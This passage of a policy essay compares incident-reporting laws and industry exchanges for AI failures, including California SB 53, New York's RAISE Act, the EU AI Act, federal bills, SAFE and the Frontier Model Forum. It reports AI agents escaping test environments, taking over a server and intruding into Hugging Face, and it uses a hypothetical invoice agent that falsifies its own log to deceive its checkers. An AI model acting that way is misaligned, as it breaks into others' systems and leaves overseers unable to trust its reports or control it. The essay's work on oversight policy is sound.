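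SB 53 does not reduce the penalty for developers that report, and a report can reveal a second violation. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not follow it. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to keeping AI agents off the internet during hacking tests, and its incident report explains that the test environment was online by mistake. The report fulfils the developer's duty to report, but it is also evidence that the developer did not follow its framework. An attorney general might be lenient with a company that reported promptly, but SB 53 does not guarantee this.

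The law is more cautious with developers' assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Large developers must send the office a summary of any such assessment, normally every three months. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may see these summaries, and they are not on the list of documents the office may pass on. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a firewall between disclosure and enforcement, and it covers especially useful information, about dangers that have not yet caused harm. But leaving the summaries off that list is weaker than forbidding their use. An attorney general investigating a developer could probably demand them from the company itself.

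SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors each quarter what it has received. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps, including the lack of protection for contractors and outside evaluators and a $10,000 limit on the state's fine for retaliation, although an employee can also sue.

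The institute also points out that any employee, not only those in safety jobs, is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53, such as a failure to report an incident. The reporting duty therefore makes concealment riskier even without state inspections, because any employee who knows about an incident can safely reveal that the company hid it. A developer deciding whether to stay silent may care more about this higher chance of discovery than about the $1 million penalty.

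### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same safety frameworks as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The two laws differ mainly in what happens to reports.

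The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office must consider sending reports to the attorney general "as appropriate", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the office decides whether to send them. It may also share summaries of internal risk, which California's law does not list. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

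The New York office is also less neutral than California's. It can itself charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current registration or for failing to correct false information in its registration, and it can write rules that require more information after an incident. The developers whose reports it reads also pay its running costs.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, provides for no intermediary. Developers must report within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The attorney general can seek the same penalties as in New York, and any money collected goes into one of the attorney general's funds. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in early July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

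Like the other two states, Illinois exempts incident reports from public-records requests. It intended to exempt whistleblowers' reports too, but the exemption refers to reports made under Section 30, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably read this as a drafting mistake, but an employee deciding whether to come forward might not want to rely on that.

Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they have complied with the rules on safety frameworks, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can see unredacted material and must describe any material deviation. Within 30 days the developer must publish the audit report and send a copy to the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and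 security details, but it has no general right to redact a passage because it is embarrassing or legally damaging. What an engineer frankly tells the auditor may therefore become evidence for the attorney general.

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on outside verification and auditing of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. As more outsiders examine developers' systems, they will hold more records of flaws, and it will matter more who can demand those records.

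### Flaws that the state laws miss

All three states define a critical safety incident narrowly and in essentially the same way. One type is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Two others are loss of control of a model and theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but these count only if they cause death or injury.

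Only the remaining type can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The invoice agent that rewrites its log deceives the engineers who check the log, and it may do so even outside a test designed to elicit deception. But a false record of supplier payments hardly shows an increased risk of mass death or $1 billion in damage, so the developer would not have to report the flaw, and probably still would not if a customer later lost money.

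Even the events of July 2026 may have fallen outside the definition. No recently disclosed incident at a leading AI company has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under SB 53 only if its agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether they had. Anthropic's three incidents probably did not qualify, because they arose from a test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet.

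The reports also contain little that other developers could learn from. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. That might be enough for an official deciding whether to investigate, but California does not require the developer to report which fixes failed or what the engineers think the cause might be.

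The three laws also do not require anyone to warn other developers promptly. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. If OpenAI had reported its intrusion only to California, Anthropic might have waited months for an entry that left out which kind of test had gone wrong.

Anonymising the entries will be difficult as well. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, whose models were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. There are probably more now, but if the table covers only a handful of companies, readers may still be able to tell which one each incident involved.

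### The European Union

One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, Article 55, applies to companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025 and the power to fine since August 2026.

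Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national product-safety regulator, in the country where it occurred. The provider usually has 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The authority can order the system off the market. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply. Amendments in 2026 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

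The definition of a serious incident is broader than the American states' definitions. It includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. But it still requires harm, so it excludes near misses and flaws that engineers find before anyone is hurt.

Article 78 requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets. This protects developers from publicity and competitors but does not stop officials from using a report in an investigation. One purpose of the rule is to protect inspections and administrative proceedings. It is therefore closer to an exemption from public-records requests than to a use bar.

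The Act offers uneven relief from penalties to companies that report their own infringements. When national authorities decide on a fine under Article 99, they must consider whether the company reported the infringement itself and how far it co-operated. A provider of a high-risk system can therefore argue for a smaller fine on that basis, though it can't know in advance how much smaller. Article 101, which governs the Commission's fines on general-purpose models, does not list self-reporting. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer has made, including under an official code of practice. It could still give credit for a prompt report, but developers of the most powerful models have less assurance of this than providers of high-risk systems such as recruitment software.

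Article 57(12) gives more protection to companies in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which they develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. A participant pays no administrative fine for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Suppose the invoice company tests its agent in a sandbox, discovers the altered logs and tells the supervising authority. If the company meets these conditions, the authority cannot fine it for any breaches of the Act this reveals. The company remains liable for any damage to other people.

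This is the strongest protection any of these laws gives a developer, but a developer earns it by accepting supervision, not by disclosing a flaw. A flaw the company found in its own lab would not qualify. In a sandbox, the authority that receives the report also has more power than a neutral body would, since it can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

### Voluntary reporting to a federal agency

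The earliest US proposal for a national channel was closer to protected disclosure. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a company that found a dangerous new capability in its model would tell the public, notify the government in confidence or quietly fix it. They proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub for failures, accidents, security breaches and other hazards, probably under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Federation of American Scientists published the plan, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also promoted it.

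Congress is now considering a similar idea in H.R. 9333. Its sponsors, who include two Democrats and a Republican, want developers to disclose flaws before anyone can exploit them, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*. Under a later version, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, NIST would run the programme in consultation with the federal cybersecurity agency.

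The bill covers flaws as well as incidents, so it would fit the invoice agent much better than the state laws do. Reports would also go to NIST, a research agency with no power to fine. But the House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, lists common definitions, technical standards and a national database, with no limit on how enforcers or plaintiffs may use a report. If the final law contained no such limit, the FTC could ask NIST for the reports.

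### Proposals for a federal duty

Most other federal proposals would both require reports and strengthen enforcement. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The act would also let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

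In July Senator Mark Warner introduced the US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which aims to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September senators were discussing a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

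Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a law in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasises her plan for the government to test AI systems. She would also require developers to promptly report loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. These categories would require reports much earlier than the state definitions do, because a safeguard can fail without hurting anyone. A separate federal bill, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA, would require reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

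The earlier a reporting duty applies, the more companies have to incriminate themselves over things that outsiders would never have seen. Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking incidents. If Congress passed these along with an early reporting duty but no privilege, each report of an agent's intrusion could lead to a lawsuit.

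None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill Congress does not pass before its new members take their seats in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 Senate seats. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, had been rewriting it to expand incident reporting. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes.

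The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will still need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Ted Cruz, the Republican who has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A narrow duty to report the worst incidents therefore seems more likely to pass than a broad one.

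### Anthropic's draft and its evaluators

Anthropic has written its own bill, AEGIS, and shared it privately with members of Congress. The policy framework behind it covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Under the draft, these companies would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts.

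To shut down a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably cause a catastrophe soon, one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The department could not use fines to force a company to stop, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

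An evaluator under this draft would be an overseer, since it would check the developer but have no power to punish it. It would not be a neutral recipient, because the law would require it to alert the body that can take the developer to court. Evaluators would also depend on the department for their registration. An evaluator unsure whether a risk was imminent would have good reason to report it, to avoid having to justify its silence later.

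Suppose an engineer tells the evaluator that agents in an unreleased system have twice escaped their test environment, and that nobody knows why. If the evaluator decided this was an imminent risk, the Commerce Department would know about it three days later, and its lawyers could start preparing a request to halt the model. A developer that expected this would want its own lawyer present before the engineer said anything about causes.

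A party can be neutral even if it has to pass on some information. NASA forwards pilots' reports of crimes and accidents, and pilots still trust it with their ordinary mistakes. The 72-hour rule in the AEGIS draft also has a high threshold, so most findings would not trigger it. But NASA has a separate rule that keeps everything else from the FAA, and Baker Botts describes no equivalent in the AEGIS draft for an evaluator's other findings. It is probably right to send warnings about the few dangers the 72-hour rule covers straight to someone who can act, but that doesn't give a developer a safe place to discuss other findings.

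### The regimes compared

The table leaves out the Senate proposals and the FRONTIER Act, whose terms are still changing. The last two rows are proposals, not law.

| Regime | Who receives the report | Can the recipient punish, or pass it on? | What limits use | Does reporting reduce the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Cannot fine, but may pass it to state agencies | Public-records exemption | No |
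| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Can fine over registration and must consider telling the attorney general | Public-records exemption | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency agency and attorney general | Yes, the attorney general can sue | Public-records exemption | No |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | Yes, the Commission can fine | Confidentiality, but officials can use it | Not a listed factor |
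| EU, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | Yes | Same | Possibly, by an unstated amount |
| EU, sandbox | Supervising national authority | Yes, and can suspend testing | Same | No fine for good-faith participants |
| H.R. 9333 | NIST | Cannot fine, but enforcers could ask for it | House Science Committee lists none | House Science Committee lists no relief |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Yes, it can ask a judge to halt a model | Baker Botts describes none | Baker Botts describes no relief |

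None of the laws already passed gives a developer a use bar, and only the EU promises any relief from fines.

### The case for reporting to an enforcer

Legislators had reason to make this choice, because the public needs someone who can order a developer to stop when a model is about to cause serious harm. A developer under commercial pressure might ignore a neutral recipient's warning but could not ignore a court order.

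A legal duty to report also covers companies that would never report voluntarily. California's legislature found that some developers were not publishing consistent and sufficient information under their voluntary commitments. The most careless company may be the least interested in a protected channel, since it runs few tests and sees little value in sharing the results. State data breach laws suggest that requiring reports to a regulator can reduce harm even without a promise of leniency.

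Protection would add little for the most serious incidents. If an AI system kills people or causes $1 billion in damage, outsiders will almost certainly learn that something happened. The developer has much less to gain from silence, and a waiver would mostly forgive companies for reporting what investigators were about to discover. Victims and voters would also struggle to accept that officials could not use the company's own account.

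This reasoning is weaker when developers must report hazards rather than harm, because an attorney general will eventually hear about a disaster but may never hear about a strange result in a test lab. The state penalties are too small to make up for the lower chance of discovery. If the invoice company had to report its flaw in all three states, and each sought the maximum penalty for a first violation, the total would be $3 million. With a 2% chance of discovery, that adds only $60,000 to the expected cost of silence, far less than the $1 million that reporting might cost in staff time and lost sales. An employee willing to talk could raise the chance of discovery, but only for a flaw that the law required the company to report.

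### The case for a protected channel beside it

Chatzipanagiotis, a legal scholar, argues that reporting AI incidents should be separate from liability for them. The argument addresses a weakness in the laws above, which use the same report both to find out what went wrong and to decide whom to punish.

The EU has already partly separated reporting from enforcement in aviation. Its 2014 regulation on reporting in civil aviation requires pilots, engineers and others to report certain events within 72 hours, and sets up a voluntary channel for other events. National authorities generally may not start proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only because someone reported it. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law takes precedence over it. Legislators can therefore make reporting compulsory in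 an industry and still protect the people who report.

However, that regulation mainly protects individuals. Separating reports from liability would do more for an AI company, which may have made a lot of money from the flawed product. But it need not remove the company's liability, since customers and enforcers could still rely on other evidence.

A second channel would be most useful for flaws that existing reporting duties don't cover, such as the altered logs, an escape that engineers stopped in time, or a safeguard that failed in a test. The developer would describe these in detail to a neutral recipient, including the engineers' guesses, and the recipient would warn other developers within days. Critical safety incidents would still go to the enforcer, who needs only the basic facts to decide whether to act.

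California's SB 53 says that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical incidents involving less powerful models. New York's office may collect more detail after an incident if it makes rules for doing so. Without protection, developers are unlikely to report much voluntarily, because a company that did so under SB 53 would face the same exposure as one required to report and would get no credit for volunteering.

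### Dividing reports between the two

Developers might send serious incidents to the neutral recipient instead of an enforcer because reports there are protected. The law could reduce this risk by stating that a protected report never fulfils a duty to report to an enforcer. A company that reported a critical safety incident only to the neutral recipient would then break the law, just as if it had told nobody. A company unsure where to report an incident could file in both places, giving the enforcer the facts and the recipient its analysis.

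The boundary would still cause disputes, because whether deception by a model shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgment, and a developer's lawyers will usually conclude that it does not. If the recipient disagreed, it could tell the developer, which would then have 72 hours to report to the enforcer. That would let a company with an honest doubt correct its decision, but it would not help much against a company that had described the incident misleadingly.

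Some of the federal proposals would also weaken the case for NIST, the most obvious recipient. NIST has no enforcement powers of its own, but it belongs to the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act, the Senate's duty-of-care plan and Anthropic's draft would all give that department or its secretary new powers over developers. If one of them passed alongside H.R. 9333, companies would be sending confidential reports to an agency whose parent department could act against them. Congress could put a legal barrier between NIST and the rest of the department, or give the reports to a body outside it.

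Reports could also reach state enforcers. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. But New York requires developers that use this option to send its office a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. Even if Congress barred federal enforcers from using those reports, New York's office would still have to consider sharing its copies with the state's attorney general.

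A federal law could override that requirement. The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would both override at least some state rules. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict, according to Lau and colleagues. A state rule that lets an attorney general use a developer's report would arguably count as stricter, so it might survive. Congress would have to say explicitly that the protection binds the states.

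States could start before Congress acts. California, for example, could bar its attorney general from using the reports that SB 53 encourages but does not require, while keeping every existing duty and penalty. The bar would not bind the FTC, other states or private plaintiffs, so it might attract few reports. But the state would give up almost nothing, because the attorney general is unlikely to receive many of those reports without protection.

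## Industry exchanges for sharing failures

Companies can start exchanging reports of failures without waiting for legislators, and some already have. Six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in 2025 to share information about certain risks from their models. In August 2026 a different group proposed a broader exchange for incidents involving AI agents. An exchange can limit which members see a report, but it cannot stop a court or an enforcement agency from demanding it.

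### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, about two dozen companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to share tools for AI security. A week later the alliance had more than 120 members and published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, three other technology companies and Hugging Face led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which invited public comments on the draft, cites NASA's aviation system as an example to follow.

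Members would report incidents and some near misses to SAFE in confidence. SAFE would look for safeguards that keep failing at different companies and recommend better ones, sometimes with tests or detection rules that others could reuse. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the usual channels for software vulnerabilities do not suit agents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent misbehaves. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes them now.

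According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, a member would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, when it breaches confidential information, or when an agent keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission to do so. The member would also have to keep the evidence, including the agent's prompts, its step-by-step traces, the tools it called and the credentials it used.

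Under SAFE, a company could not avoid reporting by claiming that it meant no harm or thought the target was simulated. This rule responds to July's events and makes SAFE broader than California's law in one respect. California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but SAFE would cover it.

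Under the draft, a member would have to notify affected organisations as soon as possible and, Cybersecurity Dive reports, tell customers within 72 hours about a credible exposure of their data. It would also have to send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and report on its repairs within 90 days.

OpenAI came close to meeting these deadlines in July without SAFE. It identified the intrusion on Monday 20 July and told the public the next day, and its confidential report would have been due on Friday 24 July. Its preliminary findings would have been due on 19 August. It published its full report a week later, although its shorter statements in July might have counted as preliminary findings. SAFE might have made more difference earlier in July. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over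 an internal server. If that had counted as a near miss, SAFE could have heard about it before the attack on Hugging Face began.

SAFE would be less useful for flaws that don't involve a break-in. The invoice agent that alters its own log has not entered anyone else's system or exposed confidential data. Its developer, even as a member, would have no duty to report the flaw unless the final rules on near misses are broad enough to include it.

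### Who would control the lessons

The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor or part of the industry will control SAFE's findings, which implies that a company could not veto the lessons others draw from its failure. But the 30-day public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company that expects a lawsuit will have a legal reason to delay publication, so this exception could give it much of the power of a veto.

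The members would still share commercial interests even if no single company could take control. Some sell security products and would learn from SAFE which companies had just found a need for them. Nvidia and other members also promote open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, and would benefit if SAFE's findings made closed models look less safe. The draft calls for independent governance and equal treatment of open and closed systems but leaves the details undecided.

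Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios. They could not run the exchange, but a company deciding whether to report would care more about what the observers could read. Railroads had a similar worry about the federal inspectors on their review teams. SAFE could avoid the problem by showing observers only de-identified findings, or by excluding agencies that can impose penalties.

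### The developers that have not joined

The Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on 9 October that Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were members but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not. All four absent companies have disclosed that their AI hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. SAFE therefore lacks the companies with the most relevant experience.

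When a journalist asked why OpenAI was not a member, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but he did not say whether OpenAI was among them. Tech.eu adds that OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so they may object less to its aims than to this way of pursuing them.

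AI companies are also discussing an alternative to exchanges. OpenAI has been talking with Anthropic and Google about safety since July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The talks followed a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body with federal oversight, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. That authority can fine its members, so a body with the same powers would be an enforcer rather than a neutral recipient of disclosures.

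### What SAFE cannot promise

SAFE's members could agree to keep reports confidential and focus on causes instead of blame, but that agreement would not bind the FTC, a state attorney general or an injured customer. Under the draft's terms, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. Axios also found no formal safe harbour for companies that report.

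TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer would request the same records that a company keeps for SAFE. For serious incidents, this adds less risk than it seems to, because a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence anyway. After a near miss, when nobody has been harmed, the company may be free to delete its logs on the normal schedule, so keeping them for SAFE preserves evidence that it would otherwise have deleted. The draft therefore adds the most legal risk for near-miss reports, which Krell considers the most valuable.

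Even a small increase in the risk of exposure could matter. If the invoice company stayed silent, it faced a 2% chance of discovery and an expected cost of $1 million. If reporting to SAFE raised that chance to 5%, through a leak or a subpoena, the expected cost would rise to $2.5 million, with no waiver to offset the increase.

Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The alliance hopes to build on the existing habit of sharing information in cybersecurity. However, companies that share such information are usually the victims of an attack, and a developer may be less willing to report an attack by its own agent.

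### No public institution in NASA's place

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported himself to NASA after clipping restricted airspace because of a garbled radio call. Writing in CircleID, he accepts aviation as a model for SAFE but objects that no public body in the proposal has NASA's role. The participating companies would be at the centre of SAFE, and governments would observe.

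He is mainly concerned about legitimacy. Whoever runs the exchange will decide what counts as an incident and which failures deserve attention, and companies close to the main AI markets will start from their own concerns. He compares this to the management of internet addresses, which the US government began handing to a private organisation in 1998. It took until 2016 to settle that organisation's international standing. He also wants SAFE to publish its lessons by default, with narrow and time-limited exceptions, so that developers outside the alliance do not repeat mistakes its members already understand.

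Accascina concedes that a private exchange can start sooner. The alliance produced its draft within a week of forming, whereas governments might spend years negotiating an institution. He wants the companies to continue but to involve public bodies from the start. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, for example, already monitors AI incidents and could help define the categories.

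This would make SAFE more representative, but its reports would be no safer from a subpoena, because Accascina would not give the public bodies access to confidential reports. A United Nations body that held the reports could offer more protection. Under a 1946 convention that the United States has joined, the UN's documents are inviolable wherever they are, so a court could not order it to hand them over. An enforcer could still demand the developer's own records, and some developers would hesitate to give details of their unreleased models to an organisation with 193 member states.

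Governments have begun to consider a public exchange. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small pilot to an online meeting of world leaders. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to share about each, then work out how to exchange the information securely. Wong pointed out that governments and businesses that use AI also see failures, including near misses that nobody is legally required to report. The pilot could therefore collect evidence without relying on developers to be candid. But it is only a suggestion, and the Straits Times coverage mentions no protection for those who report.

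### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading developers already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they support. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all of them signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways to defeat their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and acting autonomously.

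The agreement also lets members use the information only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. This is a kind of use bar that restrains rivals instead of enforcers. It addresses the fear that a competitor will use a report to improve its own products. On that concern, none of the state AI laws goes further than protecting trade secrets from public release.

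The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. In May the forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It has not published the number of reports, who made them or what changed as a result. The agreement is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell how the forum enforces it, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

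Most of the sharing described so far concerns attacks by outsiders. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* cites a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share ways of detecting Chinese rivals that copy their models by training on the output. All three companies lose if this copying succeeds, and they can help prevent it without admitting a mistake. It is much harder for a company to tell its rivals that its own agents escaped from a test.

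The events of July were a good test of the agreement, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it and it covers hacking and autonomous behaviour. Yet Anthropic reviewed its tests in response to OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI made that announcement a day after identifying the intrusion, so a private warning could hardly have come much sooner. The server takeover on 5 July was a better opportunity for a private warning. No public record shows that OpenAI told the forum about the takeover, but a confidential report would not normally leave a public record.

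The forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership and is exploring how to share with governments. It warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits, which agrees with the evidence from other industries. It also says legislators should not let participation in an exchange trigger a duty to report to the authorities. This position is also in its members' interests, and a broad version of it would let a developer keep a serious incident from the authorities by discussing it with competitors first.

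### Why rivals worry about antitrust law

Antitrust law gives competing companies a further reason to be careful about what they share. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and anyone harmed by one can sue for triple damages. Describing a flaw to rivals does not by itself restrain competition, but a report on an unreleased model can reveal what the model can do and when its developer hopes to sell it. Competitors could use this information to coordinate their plans.

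Suppose the invoice company tells two rivals that its agent alters logs, and each of them checks its own agent. This should cause little legal difficulty, because customers get safer products and the three companies still compete. If all three then agree to withdraw their agents until spring, customers have no other supplier, and a court could treat the agreement as a restriction on output. A good motive might not be a defense, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public.

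Lawyers have warned that co-ordination between the leading AI companies could break the law in this way, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to consider an exemption for work on safety, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks none is necessary. Whether an exemption is needed may depend on the activity. Amodei has called on the industry to slow down, which would require companies to agree on their output. Exchanging descriptions of flaws carries much less legal risk, and the Frontier Model Forum has done so for more than a year under rules meant to comply with antitrust law.

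Smaller competitors worry instead about falling further behind the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, argues that calls for stricter safety could help those companies stay ahead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. An exchange limited to six large companies could have a similar effect if customers came to expect safeguards that only its members knew how to build.

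*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the forum's director gave to a House subcommittee in June, called for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and they could issue a similar statement about AI flaws. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan, such as SAFE's, and tell the companies whether it intends to challenge the plan.

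Neither step would bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can bring their own antitrust cases, so only a statute could fully settle the matter. The 2015 cybersecurity law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange threat indicators for security purposes, but the altered logs probably don't qualify as threat indicators, and the law has repeatedly come close to expiring. Congress could write a lasting exemption that covers sharing safety findings but not agreements on prices, release dates or whom to supply. It could also require an exchange to admit every developer on equal terms, which would address Gomez's concern.

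### Insurers as holders of incident data

Insurers could also pool reports, since they already reward clients for disclosing problems in a way that SAFE cannot. Many liability policies cover only claims made during the policy year. If the invoice company notifies its insurer of the altered logs this year, the policy will often cover a customer's lawsuit over them next year. If the company keeps quiet and renews, the insurer may refuse to pay because the company already knew about the flaw.

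Insurers' files have helped improve safety in medicine. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began studying malpractice claims that insurers had closed. They found many deaths and brain injuries in patients who had not been getting enough oxygen, and the findings strengthened the case for monitors that detect the problem in time. But because the claims were already closed, the researchers often read them years after the injury. AI developers would need warnings much sooner, and claims data would leave out most flaws that had not yet hurt anyone.

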